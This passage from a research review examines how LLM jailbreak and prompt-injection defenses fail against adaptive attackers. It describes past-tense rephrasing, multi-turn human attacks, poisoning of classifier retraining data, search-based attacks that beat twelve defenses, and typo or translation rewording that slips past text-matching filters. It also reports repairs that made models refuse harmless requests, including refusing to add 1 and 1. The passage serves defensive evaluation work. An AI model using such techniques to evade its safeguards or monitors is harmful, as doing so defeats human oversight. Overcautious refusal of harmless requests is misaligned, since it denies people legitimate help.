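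Automatic retraining also gives attackers a new target, the generated training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could corrupt this data and make the updated classifier block harmless messages or miss jailbreaks.

### The past tense

Safety training can fail when a harmful request is reworded slightly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed 20 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

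GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests when they were made directly and 88% when they were rephrased in the past tense over repeated attempts. The first past-tense attempt alone succeeded for 57%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for the small Llama 3 8B. These figures depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-4o's rate was 65% under a different judge, but the attack was effective under every judge.

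Earlier repairs gave little protection against requests reworded in the past tense. By the second judge's count, optimized strings that researchers had built against another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o. By the same count, the past tense worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of those to GPT-4o. R2D2, a model trained specifically against optimized strings, complied with 98% of the past-tense requests by the first judge's count.

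Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, and tested it on the other 50. They also counted how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
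| No repair | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked very well on new requests once the training data contained enough refusals, but the model then refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests too. A better mix of training examples might reduce the number of harmless requests it refuses. The experiment did not test whether the repair also worked on other phrasings, such as the future tense, which had succeeded on 25% of requests to the unrepaired model.

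### From single messages to conversations

Switching from single messages to conversations is a larger change. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced human attackers to test four defenses that researchers had mostly evaluated with automated, single-message attacks. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three attackers had 30 minutes each to get an answer through an ordinary chat window.

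The comparison below counts an automated attack as successful if any of six methods worked.

| Defense | How it works | Automated, one message | Human, usually several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Alters the model's internal activity | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains the model while disturbing its internal activity | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
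| Cygnet | Alters the model's internal activity | 0% (in its developers' tests) | 70.4% |

Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense, and about 92% of the successful conversations needed more than one message. Human attackers broke Cygnet more often than RR, even though Cygnet had done better against automated attacks.

Li and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a direct comparison. The people could hold a conversation and change their approach when something failed, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation format from that of human ingenuity. The Cygnet figures come from different test setups. The four defenses were general ones, not built to stop one particular attack. Narrow patches would probably have done no better, but the study did not test any.

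### Do examples of one attack help against another?

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests new attack families more directly. With no defense, the Skeleton Key attack succeeded an average of 53.4% of the time against three small open models. After the researchers added examples of refused attacks from a different family, ReNeLLM, to the models' prompts, Skeleton Key still succeeded 42.5% of the time.

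That reduction may have had nothing to do with ReNeLLM, because Skeleton Key succeeded 40.6% of the time when the researchers used ordinary examples of refusals instead. Seeing any refusals seems to have made the models slightly more careful, and seeing refusals of a different jailbreak added no measurable protection.

Safety Context Retrieval deals with this by making new examples easy to add. The system keeps a library of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. For each user message, it finds the most similar entries and places them in the model's prompt. When a new attack appears, the developer adds about 100 examples of it to the library and doesn't have to retrain the model.

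After Chen and colleagues added examples of Skeleton Key itself, the attack's success rate fell to 20.4%. Adding examples of ReNeLLM cut that attack's success rate from 58.3% to 9.7%, and adding examples of an attack that translates requests into Marathi cut its rate from 13.3% to zero. Examples of the attack being tested therefore helped much more than examples of a different attack, but Skeleton Key still worked about one time in three on the Qwen model.

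These experiments put examples in the prompts of small models, and a large classifier trained on the same examples might generalize better. The false positive rate is also uncertain. Average scores on coding, mathematics and general knowledge tests barely changed, but such tests contain few harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

### What makes a patch broad

Varied training examples help most if new attacks are largely made from old parts. Dabas et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, present evidence that they are. The researchers broke down the attacks in 32 papers from a two-year period into basic skills. They could describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions improved as the list of skills grew. The encoded version of Crescendo in the Rapid Response benchmark is a simple example of such a combination.

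Dabas et al. therefore trained models on many different combinations of skills, which made them considerably more resistant to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping unnecessary refusals low. Both the range of skills and the amount of data mattered. For example, a hundred examples that mix stories with plays, ciphers and gradual conversations would probably protect a model better than a thousand similar stories. The approach would help less against an attack that uses a skill nobody has seen before.

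A developer can also keep generating varied attacks to train on. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a safety classifier with an automated attacker that keeps evolving, and retrains the classifier on what the attacker produces. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful content across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier in the comparison, but it could do much worse on a particular family of attacks.

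Another approach is to train the safeguard on the harmful content instead of the attack's wording. The initial library in Safety Context Retrieval contained plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks attached, but it cut the success rate of one set of optimized attack strings from 34.9% to 2.5%. These strings leave the harmful request readable, so the system could probably match it to similar requests in the library. The library was less effective against PAIR, which rewrites the request itself, lowering its success rate from 33.3% to 15.9%.

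The clearest test of this idea is *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026). Kanwat studied attacks that add text to a harmful message so that a safety classifier judges a harmless passage instead. He trained a small classifier, Shieldstral, to rate each message at least as harmful as its most harmful part, then tested it on attack structures and harmless passages kept out of the training data. The share of attacks that got past the classifier fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

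Kanwat compared the trained classifier with a filter that looks for a fixed list of suspicious patterns. The filter stopped every attack of the kinds used in training but missed about 23% of the held-out ones, nearly all because they used labels in languages the list did not cover. With the filter, the system also blocked 58.6% of harmless documents with a similar layout, such as forms and question-and-answer lists. The trained classifier blocked 5.0% of those documents, slightly less than before the repair.

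The classifier's training target also mattered. Kanwat trained a simpler version on the correct verdict for each original message. It stopped held-out attacks about equally well, but it seems to have done so partly by ignoring the added text. When the original message was harmless and the added text was harmful, it caught only about 8% of cases, while the version that looked for the most harmful part caught all of them.

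The result is impressive, though a held-out test covers only the features that the researcher thought to vary. The held-out attacks had new structures and wording, but they all put the added text in the same position. When Kanwat ran an automated search that could see the classifier's scores and revise the attack, it succeeded on 47 of 50 messages, usually by changing that position.

The repair also restored the classifier's original performance without improving it, and the original Shieldstral caught slightly less than half of harmful messages even without an attack. When Kanwat applied the same training to another classifier, Llama Guard 3, the attack success rate fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. But the share of harmless messages with similar added text that the classifier flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

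A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by screening the model's answers. Users can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, but a useful answer always has to contain the harmful information. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that filters on messages sent to OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of direct harmful requests on average but only 27% of the same requests in the past tense. The filters had much the same weakness as refusal training, but detailed harmful instructions in an answer are recognizable whatever the tense of the question. In one of Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, screening answers as well as messages reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 2% to 0.5%.

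Peng and colleagues tested only defenses that work on the user's message, partly because screening answers is slower and more expensive. Their attack variants might have succeeded even less often against a system that also checked the answers. Attackers can still get past that check by having the model disguise its answer, as they did with the first Constitutional Classifiers, but they then have to hide the harmful content in both the message and the answer, and recover a usable answer from the disguised one.

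## Why do defenses that test well fail against attackers who adapt?

Kanwat's repaired classifier blocked nearly all of a fixed set of new attacks, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks usually beat it. Researchers have found the same pattern in dozens of defenses, first for image recognition and then for language models.

### The order of moves

A developer has to commit to a defense before anyone can attack it. An attacker can then probe it, learn from each failure and try again, while the defense stays the same until the next patch. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a developer has to show there is no way through, while an attacker needs to find only one.

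A test with a fixed set of attacks reverses the order. The attackers moved first, usually against other models, and the developer may have built the defense with those same attacks in mind. The two kinds of test measure different quantities. If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds against the defense, they are:

| | Fixed attack set | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well do these n attacks work on average? | How well does the best attack within reach work? |
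| Quantity | [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n | The maximum of s(a) over all attacks the attacker can find within a budget B |

The average success rate of attacks on a defense can be close to zero while the success rate of the best attack is close to 100%. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to ask the bakery's chatbot for the lemon cake recipe, in ten kinds of 100 each, such as stories, plays and ciphers. The patched classifier blocks 990 of them, and the ten it misses are all questions about allergies. The developer tests the classifier with 200 requests from past attacks, none of which mentions allergies. The classifier blocks all 200, so the measured attack success rate is 0%.

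An attacker who has 50 tries and picks requests at random has about a 40% chance of finding one that works. A more observant attacker starts with one request of each kind. Nine get a flat refusal, but the allergy question gets a partial list of ingredients, so the attacker spends the other 40 tries on allergy questions. This raises the chance of success to 99.6%, and the attacker can reuse or share whatever worked.

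Persistence alone raised the chance from 0% to 40% in this example, and learning from the replies did the rest.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already run into the same problem with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard way to find such changes is to use the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's answer.

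Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, all of which supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. The weaknesses remained, but the standard attack could no longer find them. When the researchers estimated the gradient in other ways, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

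Developers responded by testing more carefully. Almost none had used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of the newer defenses and broke them all using only already well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to fit each one to its target. They also cautioned that the ideas behind the broken defenses might still have some merit.

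The two defenses that held up in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the classifier to resist them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this method still works but scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

The same problem occurs in language models. R2D2, the model that complied with past-tense requests, was adversarially trained against optimized strings, and the attack used in its training succeeded only 6% of the time. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse one layout, a request followed by a string. Their usual prompt, in that layout, succeeded on 12% of requests. They then switched to a prompt that gave the model an example to imitate,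 which succeeded on 90%, or 100% when they also optimized a string.

The new layout worked less well on other models, such as Llama 2. The team's standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, but a customized version worked on 72% of requests. A developer who had tested GPT-4o with only the standard prompt would have thought it safe from this attack.

### Twelve defenses for language models

The broadest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nasr and 13 other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

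Their attacks all follow the same loop: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the most promising and use them to write the next ones. The researchers carried out this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal numbers to adjust a string. The researchers found these unreliable and used them against only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.
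- **Evolutionary search** has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another grades them from 1 to 10. It could use up to 800 queries.
- **Human attackers** worked by trial and error in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the best automated result they reported for each defense. For the four filters, these are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

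| Type | Defense | How it works | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimized against known attacks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
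| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Screens text for injections | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Screens text for injections | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Screens text for injections | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Screens text for injections | 90% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a hidden key | Every case tested |
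| Secret check | MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and looks for the same actions | 95% |

The contrast with earlier tests is sharpest for MetaSecAlign. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an AI agent everyday office and travel tasks and hides prompt injections in the material it reads. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

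AgentDojo's standard injection, a fixed attack, succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 26% against PromptGuard, but never against PIGuard or MELON. It never succeeded on the smaller GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, so it couldn't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. Evolutionary search broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases and the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

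How the defenses failed helps explain why fixed tests missed the problem. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the agent of the user's task, so attackers presented their own instruction as a necessary part of that task. The filters look for text that resembles an attack, so attackers wrote text that resembled ordinary office notes. A stricter filter would have blocked more real notes too. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run. Search still succeeded in 76% of cases on a Llama model when the attacking model was given no information about MELON, and in 95% when it had the details.

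### The human contest

The contest had 40 challenges. Each combined a model, a task, and either one of five defenses or no defense. Contestants did not know which defense they faced, if any, but they solved every challenge.

Most of the contestants' submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded. Because it takes just one contestant to find and publish a method that works, a developer who looked only at that average would overestimate the defense.

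People and an evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. Together, the people broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the search attempted once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Persistence or learning?

These results don't show how much of the attackers' success came from adapting to each defense and how much came from making more attempts. Two other studies help separate these effects.

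In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses: three detectors, four changes to the model's input, and one form of extra training. They attacked agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 test cases and optimized strings. Every defense failed more than half the time. A detector trained to recognize injections caught 61% of the original ones on both agents, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama one.

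The study also compared ordinary optimized strings with strings optimized for a particular defense. Against a defense that blocks text that reads like gibberish, ordinary strings got past it and hijacked the Vicuna agent in 24% of cases, compared with 76% for strings designed to read more naturally. Both kinds were extensively optimized, so most of the difference probably came from fitting the attack to the defense.

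Zhan and colleagues had full access to the models and defenses, which outside attackers seldom have. They also tested each defense alone, and a combination might have been harder to beat.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, gave attackers much less access. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios, such as persuading a model to reveal a password. The attacking model could make 15 attempts and remember all of them, but the defending model started afresh each time.

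| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so they would probably exceed the final column's figures with more attempts. In another test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. Learning from earlier attempts seems to have helped far more here than simply trying again.

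Attackers don't always benefit from learning from earlier attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, reports that an attacking model did no better over ten adaptive turns than it would have by repeating its first turn ten times. Its first attempts already worked about 20% of the time, so at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89% of the time, leaving little room for improvement. Learning probably matters most against strong defenses, where first attempts hardly ever work.

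Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. A fixed test set often consists of attacks developed against other models, so a low success rate may just mean that the attacks don't transfer well.

In another experiment, the researchers tested a patch that added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In one scenario, where the attacker falsely claimed authority by forging an update to a paper's review scores, they fell from 13 of 45 to none. In the password scenario, which exploited a different weakness, they stayed at 18 of 45.

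### Would a real attacker have this much time?

Most real attackers may have less to work with than up to 800 queries per case and a filter's confidence scores as feedback. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left the attacker's computing power unlimited because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Their standard comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and has plenty of computing power. A code is secure only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone could manage, so a defense that a cluster of processors can beat in a day isn't secure by that standard.

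Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Developers can misjudge an attacker's limits. The creators of one image defense dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to do it and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

This is a good reason not to call a defense secure just because an attack takes a lot of resources. But it doesn't show how long a patch would last in practice, when attackers have limited resources.

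The successful searches against the 12 defenses took fairly few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defense. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. These medians exclude cases that the search never broke, so they understate the typical effort, but an ordinary attacker could easily make 46 queries.

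*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection more directly, with a cheaper and less informed attacker. The attacker doesn't know which defense it faces or exactly what the user will ask. It plants an injection, counts how often it works, and uses a language model to write a better one. On an agent using GPT-4o Mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but missed 28% of adaptive ones.

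That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't reflect budget alone. Still, it suggests that well-resourced researchers' results may overstate what a casual attacker can do, while fixed tests understate it.

Even this attacker needs to try many injections on the target agent. Someone attacking a public product can often do that with their own account, but the company may notice and close the account, a risk that neither study includes.

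### Prototypes and products

Many of the broken defenses were research prototypes, and Zhan and colleagues used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Companies might do better with larger models and several defenses at once, but Nasr and colleagues also broke Google's commercial Model Armor, and their human contestants succeeded against agents running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Their study doesn't cover the strongest safeguards companies have deployed since then, which need separate tests.

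It also leaves out defenses that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues say these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a broad move toward controlling what an agent may do with fixed rules enforced outside the model. In the AutoDojo tests, five defenses nearly stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o Mini, but the adaptive attacker made progress against all of them except Progent, which uses such rules to restrict the agent's use of its tools.

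Applying such rules requires knowing what the user wants. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on existing defenses worked much more often when users told the agent to take its actions from a document, for instance by asking it to follow whatever instructions were in an email. A rule can't easily separate the attacker's instruction from a legitimate one if the user has authorized the agent to follow either.

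Models themselves have also improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that injections that succeeded in a public contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They could reproduce only one public adaptive attack, and it rarely worked, even on the previous generation of models. Once attackers publish an adaptive attack, developers can train against it, and it becomes another fixed test.

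The Google DeepMind researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents try different strategies, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. They aim to make the target model take an action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's health data when the user asked to book a tutor. The agents still broke models that had seemed robust, and every model became easier to break as the attacker became more capable.

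The actions were mostly harmless, and the researchers had turned off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results don't show how often a real product would fail. But they do weaken the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because a capable language model can now do much of the work of tailoring an attack to its target.

### Do broken defenses still slow attackers down?

A defense that eventually fails may still be worth having if it slows attacks or stops less skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, for example. They also measured how much each defense slowed the search for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and how it affected the agent's ordinary work.

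| Defense | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 73% |
| MELON | 20 | 58% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% |

The two prompting defenses had almost no downside for the user, but they barely slowed the attacker's search. PIGuard made the attack take about three and a half times as many queries, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard looks like a better tradeoff, although the attacker still needed only 21 queries.

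The choice of underlying model mattered more than any of these added defenses. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense had a median of 58 queries, higher than Gemini with PIGuard, and it completed 72% of its ordinary tasks.

A developer can also make it harder for the attacker to learn. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier attempts, attacks succeeded in 31% of contests instead of 57%. But an attacker who can open a new session for every attempt avoids this defense, unless the developer links the sessions.

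### How to test a defense

The main advice from these studies is to try seriously to break a defense before claiming it works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own defenses by hand, since developers know best where the weaknesses might be. They also recommend making the defense easy for outsiders to test and telling human testers exactly how it works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defense except secret credentials.

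Automated attacks are useful tests, but surviving them doesn't prove that a defense is safe. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against training a defense to beat one particular automated attack, because it may then fail against a different one. They also checked every successful attack by hand. In one experiment, the attacking model had learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase, which revealed little about the defense.

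Developers can also make a defense look stronger than it is by reporting each attack's success rate separately. Suppose three attacks each work on a different third of the harmful requests. Each has a success rate of 33%, but an attacker who can use all three gets an answer to every request. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the most successful attack on each input, which would give 100% here. They also ask developers to state exactly what an attacker is allowed to know and do, so that others can check the developers' claims.

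A patch creates a new defense, so developers need to repeat the adaptive test with attackers who know about the change. Publishing how many hours and queries those attackers used would help outsiders judge the result.

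## How quickly do filters and known jailbreaks go out of date in use?

Tests with adaptive attackers measure how many queries or hours it takes to break a defense, but not how many weeks or months it would last in public use. That also depends on how many people attack it and how fast new attacks spread. Only a few studies have tracked attacks or defenses over calendar time, and most of their data come from 2023 and early 2024. These studies also measure different things, such as how long a filter stays accurate, how long people keep sharing a jailbreak, and how long the jailbreak keeps working.

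### A filter left alone for nine months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a safety classifier goes out of date if nobody updates it. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless messages came from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Peng and colleagues also used.

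Companies keep their attack logs private, so the researchers estimated which jailbreaks people were using each day. They relied mainly on archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws favored those with the most votes, which a newcomer would probably find first. The rest favored those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might prefer. This produced 3,000 samples from only 76 distinct jailbreaks. The researchers added 900 more that people had posted elsewhere online, and attached a different harmful question to nearly every sample.

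They then trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The filter still caught the great majority of attacks, but the test was fairly easy. Each of the 76 jailbreaks appeared about 40 times on average, so many of those in the later months had probably appeared earlier with a different question attached. The share of attacks caught would probably have fallen faster if more of the jailbreaks had been new.

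More importantly, nobody was trying to beat this filter. The attackers wrote their jailbreaks in 2023, before the filter existed, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about it or don't adapt to it. The rise to 5.5% therefore measures how much popular jailbreaks changed for other reasons, such as ChatGPT's own repairs. Deliberate adaptation can do far more damage, as Zhan and colleagues found when they revised prompt injections to beat a trained detector.

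### Retraining a filter on its own labels

A developer can slow this decline by retraining the filter regularly, but paying people to label every message would be too expensive. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called self-training, which works as follows:

1. People label the first month's messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and the developer trains the filter on them.
2. The filter screens the next week's messages, and the developer records its verdicts.
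3. The developer treats those verdicts as correct, adds the messages to the training data and retrains the filter.
4. The new filter screens the following week's messages, and the cycle repeats.

Over the whole period, the unchanged filter missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the self-trained filter missed 0.3%, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A filter retrained every week with human labels also missed 0.3%, so the human labels made no measurable difference.

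Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Suppose the bakery's filter has learned to block stories about a retired baker. It might recognize a story about a retired pastry chef, and after learning from that story it might recognize a play about one. Self-training can continue as long as each new jailbreak resembles the earlier ones closely enough for the filter to label it correctly.

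The method needs enough human-labeled data to start with. When the researchers used only one week of it, the filter's own labels were much less useful. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the filter missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | Missed, using the filter's own labels | Missed, using human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
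| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

After a full month of labeled data, by contrast, monthly self-training did as well as weekly self-training in the final month of the test. Retraining the filter on only the half of the messages it was least sure about, to save computing power, made it slightly worse than never retraining it. The filter probably mislabels those messages most often.

Self-training fails when a new kind of attack appears suddenly. The researchers tested this with attacks from two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from the data. The self-trained filter caught only 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN ones. If such attacks appeared in real traffic, the filter would label most of them harmless. The developer would then retrain it on those wrong labels, which could make it more confident in its mistakes.

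Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks at what a message does to the model instead of how it is worded. It takes each message that has drawn a harmful answer, replaces the harmful question with ten others in turn, and checks the model's answers. If several of these are also harmful, the message is probably a universal jailbreak. This system caught 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks.

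It can't replace the filter, because it only examines a message after the model has answered. It also had a false positive rate of 1%, while the researchers evaluated the filter at 0.1%. They suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the filter's training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes another kind of alarm, which monitors the whole stream of attacks and alerts the developer when the overall character of the attacks changes. This alarm doesn't classify individual messages, but it could warn a developer when self-training is no longer safe.

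### How long jailbreaks circulated and worked

Many of the jailbreaks in that dataset came from an earlier study, *Do Anything Now* (2023), in which Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger groups.

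These figures measure the time between the first and last posts the researchers found. People can go on sharing a prompt that no longer works, or keep using one that nobody posts anymore. A group with more posts also tends to cover a longer period simply because it has more dates. People were still posting prompts from several of the large groups when the collection ended in December 2023, so those groups may have lasted longer than the figures show.

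Some attackers also tried to make their prompts last longer by keeping them private. Users of one chat server asked others not to spread a group of prompts to public platforms, where developers might notice them. The prompts took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer who watches only public sites might not start repairing a jailbreak until months after people begin using it.

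Shen and colleagues measured effectiveness separately by testing 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on three dated versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version | Direct requests answered | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one, but most failed on the November version. The model answered about the same share of direct requests in each version. That share was high because the forbidden questions included milder topics such as legal advice and political lobbying.

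By November, a request with an old jailbreak added was less likely to succeed than the same request made directly. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside a jailbreak that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Whatever the change was, it seems to have made the model recognize the jailbreak's text rather than the harm in the question.

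A safeguard that recognizes text is easy to get around by changing the text. When the researchers put typing errors into 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back instead raised it to 60.0%. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a prompt's earlier success rate, so the ideas behind the prompts still worked even though their exact wording had gone out of date.

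Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated their jailbreak attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later retitled *JailbreakRadar*. Success rates on GPT-3.5 fell sharply on February 16, 2024, when OpenAI made the model's general name point to a newer version. Jailbreaks written by people and most encoding attacks largely stopped working. The success rates of three automated methods, PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, stayed fairly stable, probably because these methods keep generating new wording, which leaves developers no single well-known text to block.

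Nearly all the attacks kept working about as well as before on GPT-4, whose name pointed to the same version throughout. In these tests, jailbreaks mostly went out of date when the developer released a new version. How well they worked sometimes shifted slightly under an unchanged version name, which may reflect the kind of unannounced safety changes that *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes.

Together, the two studies also show a delay in deployment. OpenAI released the more resistant version of GPT-3.5 on November 6, 2023, but according to Chu and colleagues, the general model name pointed to the June version until February 16, 2024. Software that used the general name therefore kept running the June version, which the old jailbreaks beat about two-thirds of the time, for another 102 days. The ChatGPT website may have changed sooner.

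### Repairs in an online game

Unlike these studies, the online game Tensor Trust shows defenders and attackers responding to each other. Each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, which should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the right code. Other players try to trick the model into giving that reply, and take part of the balance if they succeed. Players can read every attack on their account in full, which helps them repair their defenses.

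In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including players' tests of their own defenses. They grouped attacks into families of texts that share most of their short character sequences. Each family is therefore roughly one attack and its edited copies, which is much narrower than a family such as persuasion or encoding.

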